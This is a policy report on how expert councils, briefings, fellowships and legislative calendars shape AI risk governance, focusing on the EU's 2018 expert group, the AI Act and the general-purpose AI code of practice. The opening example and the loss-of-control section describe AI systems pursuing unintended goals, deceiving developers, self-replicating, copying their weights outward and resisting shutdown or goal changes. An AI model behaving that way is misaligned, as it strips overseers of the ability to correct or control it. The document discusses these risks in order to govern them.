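# Getting Long-Term AI Risk into Government: Expert Councils, Closed Briefings and Electoral Cycles

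## How outside experts reach lawmakers, and the timetables lawmakers work to

Long-term AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including human extinction and the loss of human control over those systems. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of most of its research. The system could then pursue a goal its developers never intended, copy itself onto computers the company does not control and, if it is capable enough, stop people from shutting it down.

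The name "long-term AI risk" comes from a time when most researchers thought the systems it concerns were decades away. Many experts now expect them within years, so a legislator who takes "long-term" to mean that a successor can deal with the matter has misunderstood the warning. Governments have begun to treat parts of the risk as current business. In October 2026 a White House task force on AI, with 120 days to finish its work, commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

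That commission is an example of one channel, the expert advisory council. Two others are closed briefings and specialists who work inside a government office for a fixed period. Legislators use all three because they have few staff and many subjects to cover.

### Why legislators look outside

In 2021 a member of the US House of Representatives could employ 18 permanent staff and four additional ones. On average, about seven of them worked in the member's home district, on jobs such as helping constituents, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Feasibility of adjusting statutory limit on number of employees of member office* (2021). That leaves perhaps a dozen people in Washington to cover everything Congress deals with, including AI. British MPs have even fewer staff. The total number of House staff barely grew between 1977 and 2023, from 8,831 to 9,247, according to the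 Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023). Over those years staff moved from committees, where subject knowledge tends to build up, to members' personal offices.

Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995, when it lost them under the Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding that capacity. Congress still has a nonpartisan research office, the Congressional Research Service, but it has a backlog of bill summaries. Its director told a House committee that the service had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills to clear the backlog, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*). She asked for a recurring $1.6 million for more specialised models and five technical staff. Senate staff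 may use three chatbots but no AI agents, according to an internal notice cited in NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). Agents are more capable and carry out tasks on their own, and much of the regulatory debate is about them.

Demand for AI rules is rising. Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, and two House members released a draft of nearly 270 pages on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with only the instruction that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Company-sponsored briefings supply much of the knowledge that staff lack. Companies also lobby. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying,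 Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, though AI was only one of several subjects that Meta and Google lobbied on.

The shortage matters most in Washington because Congress writes its own laws. In Britain, civil servants draft most of the bills that pass. The EU's executive, the European Commission, proposes nearly all EU legislation. An expert who wants to shape a first draft therefore needs to reach different people in each place.

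### The three channels

An idea becomes law in stages. Somebody puts the problem on the agenda, somebody drafts a text, legislators amend it, and officials enforce it, often after writing the detailed rules the law left to them. Different channels give outside experts access to different stages.

An expert advisory council is a group of outside specialists appointed by a government or parliament to give advice but not make decisions. The body that wants the advice normally picks the advisers. An agency head, or sometimes the president, usually does this for US federal committees, and the European Commission or one of its departments does it for EU expert groups. The government bears the cost, which is small. US agencies can choose whether to pay members. Commission experts ordinarily receive travel expenses and no fee, though *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert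 groups* (2016) allows up to €450 a day in exceptional cases. Councils leave the fullest public record of any channel, typically a list of members, agendas, minutes and often a report.

Councils do most of their work before a bill exists or after it has passed. The Commission's groups advise on legislative proposals, on carrying out existing law, and on delegated acts, the detailed rules that a law empowers the Commission to adopt. American committees mostly advise the agencies that apply the law. Congress can also require reports from them. By statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee must report at least every three years to the president and ten congressional committees. A body on that schedule is badly placed to comment on amendments that change daily.

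A closed briefing is a meeting where lawmakers or officials hear from outsiders or specialists without the public or press present. The organizer, which may be a party leader, a university, a campaign group or a company, chooses the speakers and usually pays for the meeting. There is generally no duty to publish anything, so others learn only what the participants choose to tell them.

Organisers write up some of the less private events. In August 2022 Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) brought 25 congressional staff from both parties to its campus for three days. The institute's own account, *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), describes talks by Stanford people on jobs, data privacy, deepfakes, healthcare and competition from China. The host of an event like this decides which risks the audience hears about, and loss of human control is not among the topics the account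 names.

Briefings can also be very short. In 2026, researchers from Oxford spent an afternoon in Westminster giving parliamentarians briefings, designed to last under five minutes, on how Britain could secure access to frontier AI. A public research fund paid for the trip. Wymes (2026) recalls in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that some visitors knew the field in detail, others were new to the concepts, and few conversations followed the script. Briefings are quick to arrange and can happen at any stage. They are well suited to times when legislators themselves are deciding something, such as whether to take up an issue or how to vote on an amendment.

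Secondments and fellowships place outside experts within government. In a secondment, someone employed or paid by another organisation works in government temporarily. A fellow is a specialist who works in a government office for a fixed period, often funded by a foundation, professional society or company. Commonly, the sponsor chooses the candidates and the host office selects from among them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, trains specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports more than 50 placements and says that every fellow who finished stayed in policy or public service. These figures come from a supporter and cover only careers, so they don't show whether the fellows changed any law.

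Fellows' names are often public, but the memos they write for their employers generally are not. A fellow in a legislator's office can help draft a bill and follow it through every amendment, and a fellow in an agency can work on enforcement. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, rather than placing new people there.

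### Rules on openness and balance

Congress passed the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (FACA) in 1972, after a House inquiry found that advisory committees had multiplied with little consistency or public scrutiny. The Act generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Each must file a charter, announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. Agencies can close a meeting for listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. If a presidential committee issues public recommendations, the president must tell Congress what action will follow or why none will.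 The Act places no similar duty on agencies.

The gaps matter a good deal for AI:

- **Congress.** FACA was written for the executive branch. Congress can choose to apply it to a committee of its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains, but by default a senator can gather AI executives in private with no notice, no minutes and no attempt at balance.
- **The Federal Reserve and the CIA.** Both are exempt. In August 2026 Democratic lawmakers objected that three people on the Federal Reserve's AI task force had "direct financial ties to the AI industry", and asked for workforce perspectives on the panel (Bracken (2026), in *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*, has the story). FACA's balance rule was no use to them.
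- **State bodies.** The Act does not reach a committee that advises state officials, so a governor's panel on AI falls outside it.
- **Individual advice.** A group that meets only so that each person can give a separate opinion, or to exchange facts, is not covered. Nor is a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee instead of to the government.

Conflict-of-interest checks are also patchy. Members who serve as temporary government employees must disclose their finances, but those who openly represent an industry or a union need not, because they are expected to be partial.

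FACA also gives committees little protection against abolition. Under the act, the government must keep their number to the minimum necessary. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), from the public radio station KNAU, cites a count in the journal *Nature* that the second Trump administration has closed more than 100 science-focused committees. A committee on long COVID was closed before its first meeting. The White House called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", while former members and science groups respond that agencies have lost independent criticism.

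The EU takes the opposite approach to meetings. The Commission's roughly 660 expert groups and 460 sub-groups meet in private unless a majority of members and the responsible department agree otherwise. The Commission has recorded 178 public meetings since December 2017, or about one for every six groups and sub-groups over more than six years. It argues in its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information* that experts need mutual trust and speak more freely behind closed doors. Openness is supposed to come from agendas, minutes and members' submissions, which departments must publish unless a legal exception applies.

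The 2016 rules require a public call for applications, open for at least four weeks, for most seats that do not belong to public authorities. The Commission can skip the call for urgent or overriding reasons. Individuals who sit in a personal capacity must declare their interests, which the Commission publishes. Companies, campaign groups and others who represent an interest must instead join the EU's lobbying register. Departments must aim for a balanced spread of expertise and interests, but only "as far as possible". Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that the reform left big business dominant.

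The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was gentler. In her February 2025 *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, she welcomed the Commission's training and internal monitoring, but noted that there were no deadlines for publishing documents and no duty to reveal that a department had withheld one. She suggested fixes and closed the case. The Commission also does not tell its experts what it did with their advice. The rules exclude one-off meetings, so, like FACA, they do not cover an ordinary briefing.

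### Terms, sessions and budget rounds

Advice also has to arrive at a time when somebody can act on it. The three systems run on quite different calendars.

| | UK Parliament | US Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | House of Commons: up to five years; the prime minister can call an election sooner | House: two years. Senate: six years, with about a third of seats up every two years | Parliament and Commission: five years |
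| When unfinished bills lapse | End of each session (usually about a year) unless Parliament carries the bill over; always at a general election | End of each two-year Congress, in early January of odd-numbered years | Proposals survive elections unless the Commission withdraws them; Parliament's unfinished work lapses unless its new leaders resume it |
| Budget round | Yearly, from April; spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years | Yearly, from 1 October, with stopgap funding when Congress is late | Seven-year framework (the current one ends in 2027), with a budget each year inside it |

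The American deadline is the harshest. When a new Congress sits in January 2027, with Democrats taking over the majority, any AI bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but they have to start again at the first stage. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has already asked the incoming members for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). In Britain, a minister whose bill runs out of time in a session can ask to carry it over, but a private member's bill, one introduced by a legislator outside the government, usually lapses.

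Budgets follow a different timetable from elections, so an advisory body or a testing institute can survive an election and lose its money in the next spending round. Many advisory bodies also have expiry dates. FACA committees generally need renewal every two years, and some EU groups end with the Commission that created them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2026 establishing the Simplification Platform* (2026), which set up an expert group on simplifying EU law, tied members' appointments to the Commission's mandate and allowed the group to run until 31 October 2029.

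## The European Union's expert group on AI and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 outside specialists to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The EU had no law specific to AI until it adopted the AI Act in 2024, and several of the Act's main duties come from the group's guidelines. The group's first draft also had a passage on the risks of far more advanced AI, but the members cut nearly all of that passage.

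### How the group worked

The Commission chose the members through an open call. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that they came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. Hers is an insider's account and often a defence. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 seats, half of the total. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four were experts in ethics.

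The group worked by consensus and would vote only if consensus failed. Members who disagreed with the result could withhold their signature and write a dissent, though nobody did. Smuha argues that under this rule no sector could impose its views on the others. That is true, but the rule also gives members who are willing to walk out a lot of power to get a passage removed.

The members had only six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them, with the policy recommendations due soon after. A Commission group on digital technology and the labour market also had nine months, but it had nine members, compared with the AI group's 52. The AI group met nine times and received comments on its draft from more than 500 people and organisations.

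The expert group published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. They contain four broad principles, seven requirements for AI systems and a list of questions developers can use to check their own work. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements the same day in a formal policy paper, which it rarely does for an expert group. Smuha was not very surprised, because the members represented so many interests that the group had already been through most of the arguments the Commission's departments would otherwise have had with each other.

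The group published its 33 policy and investment recommendations in June. It asked governments to consider measures including compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The group then revised its checklist after a trial with outside organisations and disbanded in July 2020 (Zara, 2024, *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union*).

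### The red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held several workshops. Their list included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

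Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, as one of those responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. This account therefore comes from two members on the losing side, though the documents support its main point. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, lists similar items under the milder heading "critical concerns", with a note that members could not agree how far they were concerns at all. The final version does not contain the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

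Under the final guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a developer who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger therefore went too far when he concluded that no non-negotiable principle was left. But the group had given up its list of forbidden uses. Outsiders could have held a company to that list much more easily than to a principle such as human dignity, which any company can claim to respect.

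### The passage on longer-term concerns

The draft's section on "potential longer-term concerns" was one paragraph with four footnotes. In it the group observed that all existing AI was limited to particular domains, then looked further ahead and named three possibilities:

- AI that has conscious experiences
- AI that forms its own moral judgements and acts on them
- artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, which improves itself without supervision.

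One footnote explained the danger of self-improving AGI. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. Even if the designers had carefully given the original system human values, they could not be sure that its successors would keep them. The group thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, and it wanted resources put into reducing the uncertainty.

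No other subject caused as much argument. The public consultation did not help, because the commenters were as divided as the members. Smuha recalls that the group debated AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption. Most members accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in.

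The final guidelines keep a few general sentences recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, although Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely. The guidelines omit the argument about self-improvement and put the examples in a footnote, where the group recorded that some members took them seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, shared Metzinger's disappointment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he quoted Metzinger's verdict that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

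Industry pressure is a poor explanation for this cut. The two members named as objecting were academics, and Smuha writes that opinions on AGI often did not follow sector lines. The objectors' view was also common in 2019, when many AI researchers regarded talk of AGI as a distraction from harms that were already happening. A council that works by consensus puts forward what its members can agree on, and these members did not agree about AGI. Legislators who read the final guidelines would have found the disagreement only in the footnotes.

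### From guidelines to legal duties

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time she instead produced a consultation document, the White Paper of February 2020. The Commission describes it as "largely inspired" by the group's work, but Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a fellow ethicist in the group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

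The Commission proposed the bill in April 2021. The bill put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for these systems from the group's guidelines. The table compares the guidelines' seven requirements with the Act as adopted in 2024.

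| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Yes. Providers must design systems that people can oversee, and users must assign competent staff to do it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Yes. Providers must manage risks and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | In part. The Act has rules on the quality of training data, but leaves privacy mainly to existing data protection law |
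| Transparency | Yes. Systems must keep logs, and providers must supply technical documentation and instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | In part. Providers must check their data for bias and make systems accessible to disabled people. Diverse teams and consultation are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct |
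| Accountability | In part. Providers need a quality management system and an assessment before sale, and people can demand an explanation of some decisions |

An inspector can check most of what became a duty, such as a log, a technical file or a named person with the authority to stop the system. In the White Paper, the Commission had also identified gaps in existing law on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covered privacy. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, still mention all seven requirements, but as non-binding principles.

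Three of the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list also returned in some form in the Act. The fourth, autonomous weapons, dropped out because the Act does not apply to military systems. The Act prohibits social scoring, and the group itself had called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in its June 2019 recommendations. The Act also stops police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats, and requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Metzinger and Bergmann's list did better in binding law than it had in a voluntary document, but they can't take all the credit, because the European Parliament and civil rights groups also pushed hard for bans.

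### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing". Speaking to university leaders in 2019, he defined it as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. In a newspaper article, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject.

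The critics' first objection was to the membership, which Pachl thought too dominated by industry for the group's mandate. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a trade association that was also represented, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

Some of the academics had links to industry as well. Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google. The draft took its ethical principles from the AI4People project, whose authors included Floridi, Dignum, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Christoph Lütge, who went on to head a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich. Despite these ties, it is hard to find an industry slant in the principles, since four of the five came from a standard textbook of medical ethics.

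The group stopped work on its legislative recommendations in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late. Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited companies that wanted no new law.

Smuha replies that the critics blamed the wrong people. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to write anything else. The Commission had included companies because they would have to apply the voluntary text. Nobody had declared a pause on legislation, and the group stated in the guidelines that they were no substitute for it. In its recommendations, less than three months later, the group asked governments to consider binding rules, although Bonefeld-Dahl led the drafting jointly with Pachl. Metzinger himself accepted that the companies had a good argument when they said strict standards could drive AI research to countries with lower ones.

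Later events support only a weaker version of the charge. Companies that hoped the guidelines would take the place of a law were disappointed, as the Commission proposed one two years later and based much of it on the guidelines. Writing the guidelines may still have delayed the law, but it is difficult to say by how much, because the Commission would have needed some account of what trustworthy AI requires before drafting a law.

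### Lobbying or legal form?

*What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis from Leiden University (Lake, 2026), offers a different explanation of what survived. Lake argues that advice gets into EU law if officials can turn it into a duty that authorities can enforce, more or less regardless of who gave it, while broad values and grand strategies are left out.

Lake studied the public consultation on the White Paper, not the expert group. He used fixed word patterns to find the sentences in 326 position papers that made a policy claim, about 9% of all sentences. He then grouped the papers into six clusters by the themes they stressed, and measured how closely each cluster resembled the White Paper and the final Act. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry-oriented cluster. From the White Paper to the Act, similarity fell most for that cluster and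 one focused on innovation. It fell least for a cluster concerned with standards, risk assessment and oversight, and the rights-oriented papers were in between.

The companies' papers did worse than one would expect if lobbying power had decided the outcome, but this is weak evidence that it didn't. Any regulation contains more procedure than a consultation document does, so papers about procedure were likely to end up closer to it whatever happened in the negotiations. The method also records mainly which themes a paper stresses, so a company that succeeded in weakening an oversight duty could still show up as a loser. Lake acknowledges that he did not observe the negotiations and cannot prove causes, and that his word patterns may miss the precise legal arguments that law firms and business associations tend to make. The caption on the chart of his main result also contradicts his text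 about which direction the scale runs.

His idea explains part of what happened to the expert group's advice, since it is hard to inspect a company for "societal well-being". In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger complained that the draft law ignored his proposal for a chair in AI ethics at every European university. He also complained that it dismissed autonomous weapons in a single sentence, and blamed the arms lobby. However, a law about products on the single market is an odd place to create university posts, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Some members of the group had also wanted to leave weapons to national governments.

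Legal form explains other cases poorly. Energy use is easy to measure, and the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document it, but it places no equivalent duty on developers of high-risk systems. Legal form also doesn't explain why the red lines were cut from the guidelines, which had no legal force. Bans are among the most enforceable kinds of rule, and the EU later enacted several. Industry pressure, as Metzinger and Pachl describe it, is still the best explanation for that deletion. The passage on AGI was also removed before anyone started drafting a law. Legal form probably mattered a good deal once officials were writing the bill, but much less while 52 people were trying to agree on a text.

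### Why general-purpose models came late

The 2021 bill had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. This gap arose because the Commission had sorted AI systems by use, and a system counted as high-risk based on what its provider intended it for. A model that can screen job applicants, write poems and debug software has no single intended use, so it fell into no category. The expert group had left the same gap. It wrote its guidelines with particular applications in mind and assumed that all current AI was domain-specific, which was reasonable in 2018.

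Member states first raised general-purpose AI systems in late 2021, in a compromise text that mentioned them mainly to exempt their makers from the Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later, member states agreed that some duties should apply to such systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific obligations on the models behind them. France, Germany and Italy pushed for company codes of conduct instead until shortly before the final deal that December.

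The Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All of them have some documentation duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models can cause, have further duties. Novelli, Hacker, Floridi and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, list these as testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Novelli and colleagues think this threshold is quickly going out of date because smaller models keep getting more capable.

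The legislators' examples of systemic risk in the recitals include problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the footnote on self-improving AGI that the expert group had dropped in 2019. The group had disbanded more than three years before the deal, so it had no part in bringing the idea back.

A code of practice now spells out the duties for general-purpose models. The Act also created two advisory bodies to do work the Commission had once given to a single group. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and a separate Advisory Forum includes companies and campaign groups.

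## Independent experts and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it contains very little detail on how to do so. Thirteen outside experts supplied most of the missing detail between September 2024 and July 2025 in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must always examine four risks, including loss of control, which the 2018 expert group had reduced to a footnote.

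### Why the detail went into a code

Legislators settled the rules for general-purpose models in a hurry at the end of 2023, when there was no agreed way to test whether a model could deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon. The EU normally leaves such details to technical standards, but the European standards bodies take years to write them, and the duties were due to apply from August 2025. Article 56 of the Act therefore made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready that August, the Commission could set common rules itself.

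Until standards exist, a developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties. A developer that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

A code is also easier to revise than an Act that took three years to negotiate. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a general EU preference for "future-proof" laws, which avoid prescribing technical solutions that may soon be obsolete. But this flexibility means that whoever drafts the code decides questions the European Parliament would otherwise have voted on, such as which risks a company has to test for.

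### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders. It set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it.

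Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, chaired the group on technical measures. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

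Participants could comment as much as they liked, but the chairs decided what went in, so nobody could get a passage removed by threatening to leave, as members of the 2018 group could. Companies could still threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code that no major developer signs is of little use.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, attributes much of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs' hands-on knowledge and long hours. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) contrasts them with the generalists on many earlier European expert groups, who were often "far away from advanced tech developments".

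### Loss of control, from first draft to final chapter

The first draft already listed loss of control as a systemic risk. It had a separate entry for using models to automate AI research, on the grounds that this could speed up AI development unpredictably. By the third draft the compulsory list had four entries: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Large-scale discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the risks that companies only had to consider.

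The final chapter defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the model's resistance to having its goals changed. Automated research appears again here, as one way people might lose control.

Several things probably helped keep the risk in the code. The legislators had already mentioned problems of control in the Act's recitals, so the chairs did not have to argue that the subject belonged in the law. Bengio and some of his colleagues took the danger seriously. The largest developers had published safety policies covering some of the same dangers, so this part of the code was easier for them to accept than a wholly new duty would have been.

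A signatory has to deal with loss of control at each stage of a model's life:

- **Planning.** The company writes a safety and security framework. In it, the company defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels it would accept and why.
- **Testing.** It works out how people could lose control of the model and tests for the relevant abilities and tendencies. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find anyone qualified.
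- **Deciding.** It compares the results with its own limits, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.
- **Securing.** It protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, against theft. This includes theft by the model itself.
- **Reporting.** It gives the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, and reports serious incidents afterwards. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, the limit is five days.

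The third step is the weak point, because the company sets its own limit for acceptable risk and the code contains no common figure for the AI Office to check it against. The AI Office can still challenge a limit it finds too generous, but only by disputing the company's judgement.

### The complaint about access

In each drafting round, model providers met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops that other participants could not attend. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were among the companies invited. Campaigners, publishers and small firms mostly had written comments and large online meetings, where participants submitted questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, argued in April 2025 that the workshops amounted to privileged access. They believed the companies had used this advantage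 to weaken the code.

Before the drafting began, the Commission explained that the chairs needed to hear directly from providers, as the code's main addressees, and that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops. That is a fair reason for holding the meetings, since chairs need to ask people who run tests whether a proposed test is practicable. It is a weaker reason for not giving civil rights groups, for example, a workshop of their own, and other participants would receive the minutes only after the discussion had ended.

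The evidence for unequal access is strong because the Commission itself announced the workshops. It is harder to establish whether the workshops changed the text. The demotion of discrimination fits the critics' account, but loss of control stayed on the list throughout, and two large companies rejected all or part of the final code.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control, and objected to the rest, particularly on copyright.

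Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Refusing was legal, but the Commission had warned that companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information.

Signatories also have ongoing contact with the regulator through a taskforce on how to apply the code. The taskforce has met at least four times, according to the European Commission.

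### What European experts expected

Ojanen and his co-authors, most of them at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, had asked specialists about rules of this kind shortly before the drafting began. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey that questions experts in several rounds and is meant to draw out their disagreements, whereas an ordinary Delphi study tries to bring them to a common forecast.

The researchers tested their questions at a meeting in Brussels in October 2023 and invited 203 people the following April. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the study had 29 participants. They were mainly academics, think-tank and NGO staff, and officials from the Commission and Parliament. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

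In the first round, respondents rated statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for how likely they were and one for how desirable. The answers were often far apart:

| Statement | Likelihood | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% thought it likely | 86% thought it undesirable |
| Strong global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% thought it likely | 86% thought it desirable |
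| Governments will severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds in the next few years | 46% thought it unlikely | 48% thought it desirable |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap". They also found it for citizen participation, which respondents wanted but did not much expect. Some of the gap comes from the questions, because almost any ambitious goal with a near deadline will look more desirable than likely. The third row shows that even among people who work on AI policy, barely half wanted severe restrictions on the most capable models. Several respondents said they worried more about near- and medium-term harms than about extinction.

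In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on "industry self-regulation" through standards, company assessments and codes of practice. But they answered before drafting of the code had begun, and the question grouped several instruments under an unflattering label. A code that independent experts draft and a regulator enforces is somewhat different from what they rejected.

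The respondents agreed most about enforcement. When they rated what would keep EU rules up to date, 84% considered resources for the AI Office and national authorities important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies.

These findings come from a small number of people. The study also departs from the usual Delphi method, because the researchers let new experts join in the second round and did not show the panel its full first-round results. It is better read as two linked surveys of the Brussels policy world than as a forecast that experts refined together.

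### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed two bodies to help enforce the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The appointments came late, after duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025 and applications for the Scientific Panel had closed that September.

The panel has 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and must publish their interests. Member states insisted on national quotas. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or associated European countries, with one to three from each country. Zenner doubted that every small state could supply someone who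 knew the most advanced models well, and wanted the Commission to choose on expertise alone.

The quotas left room for ten people from outside the EU and its associated countries, including Bengio. Like him, members Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard had led the drafting of the code. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who have worked on long-term AI risk for years therefore have a much stronger position here than in 2018.

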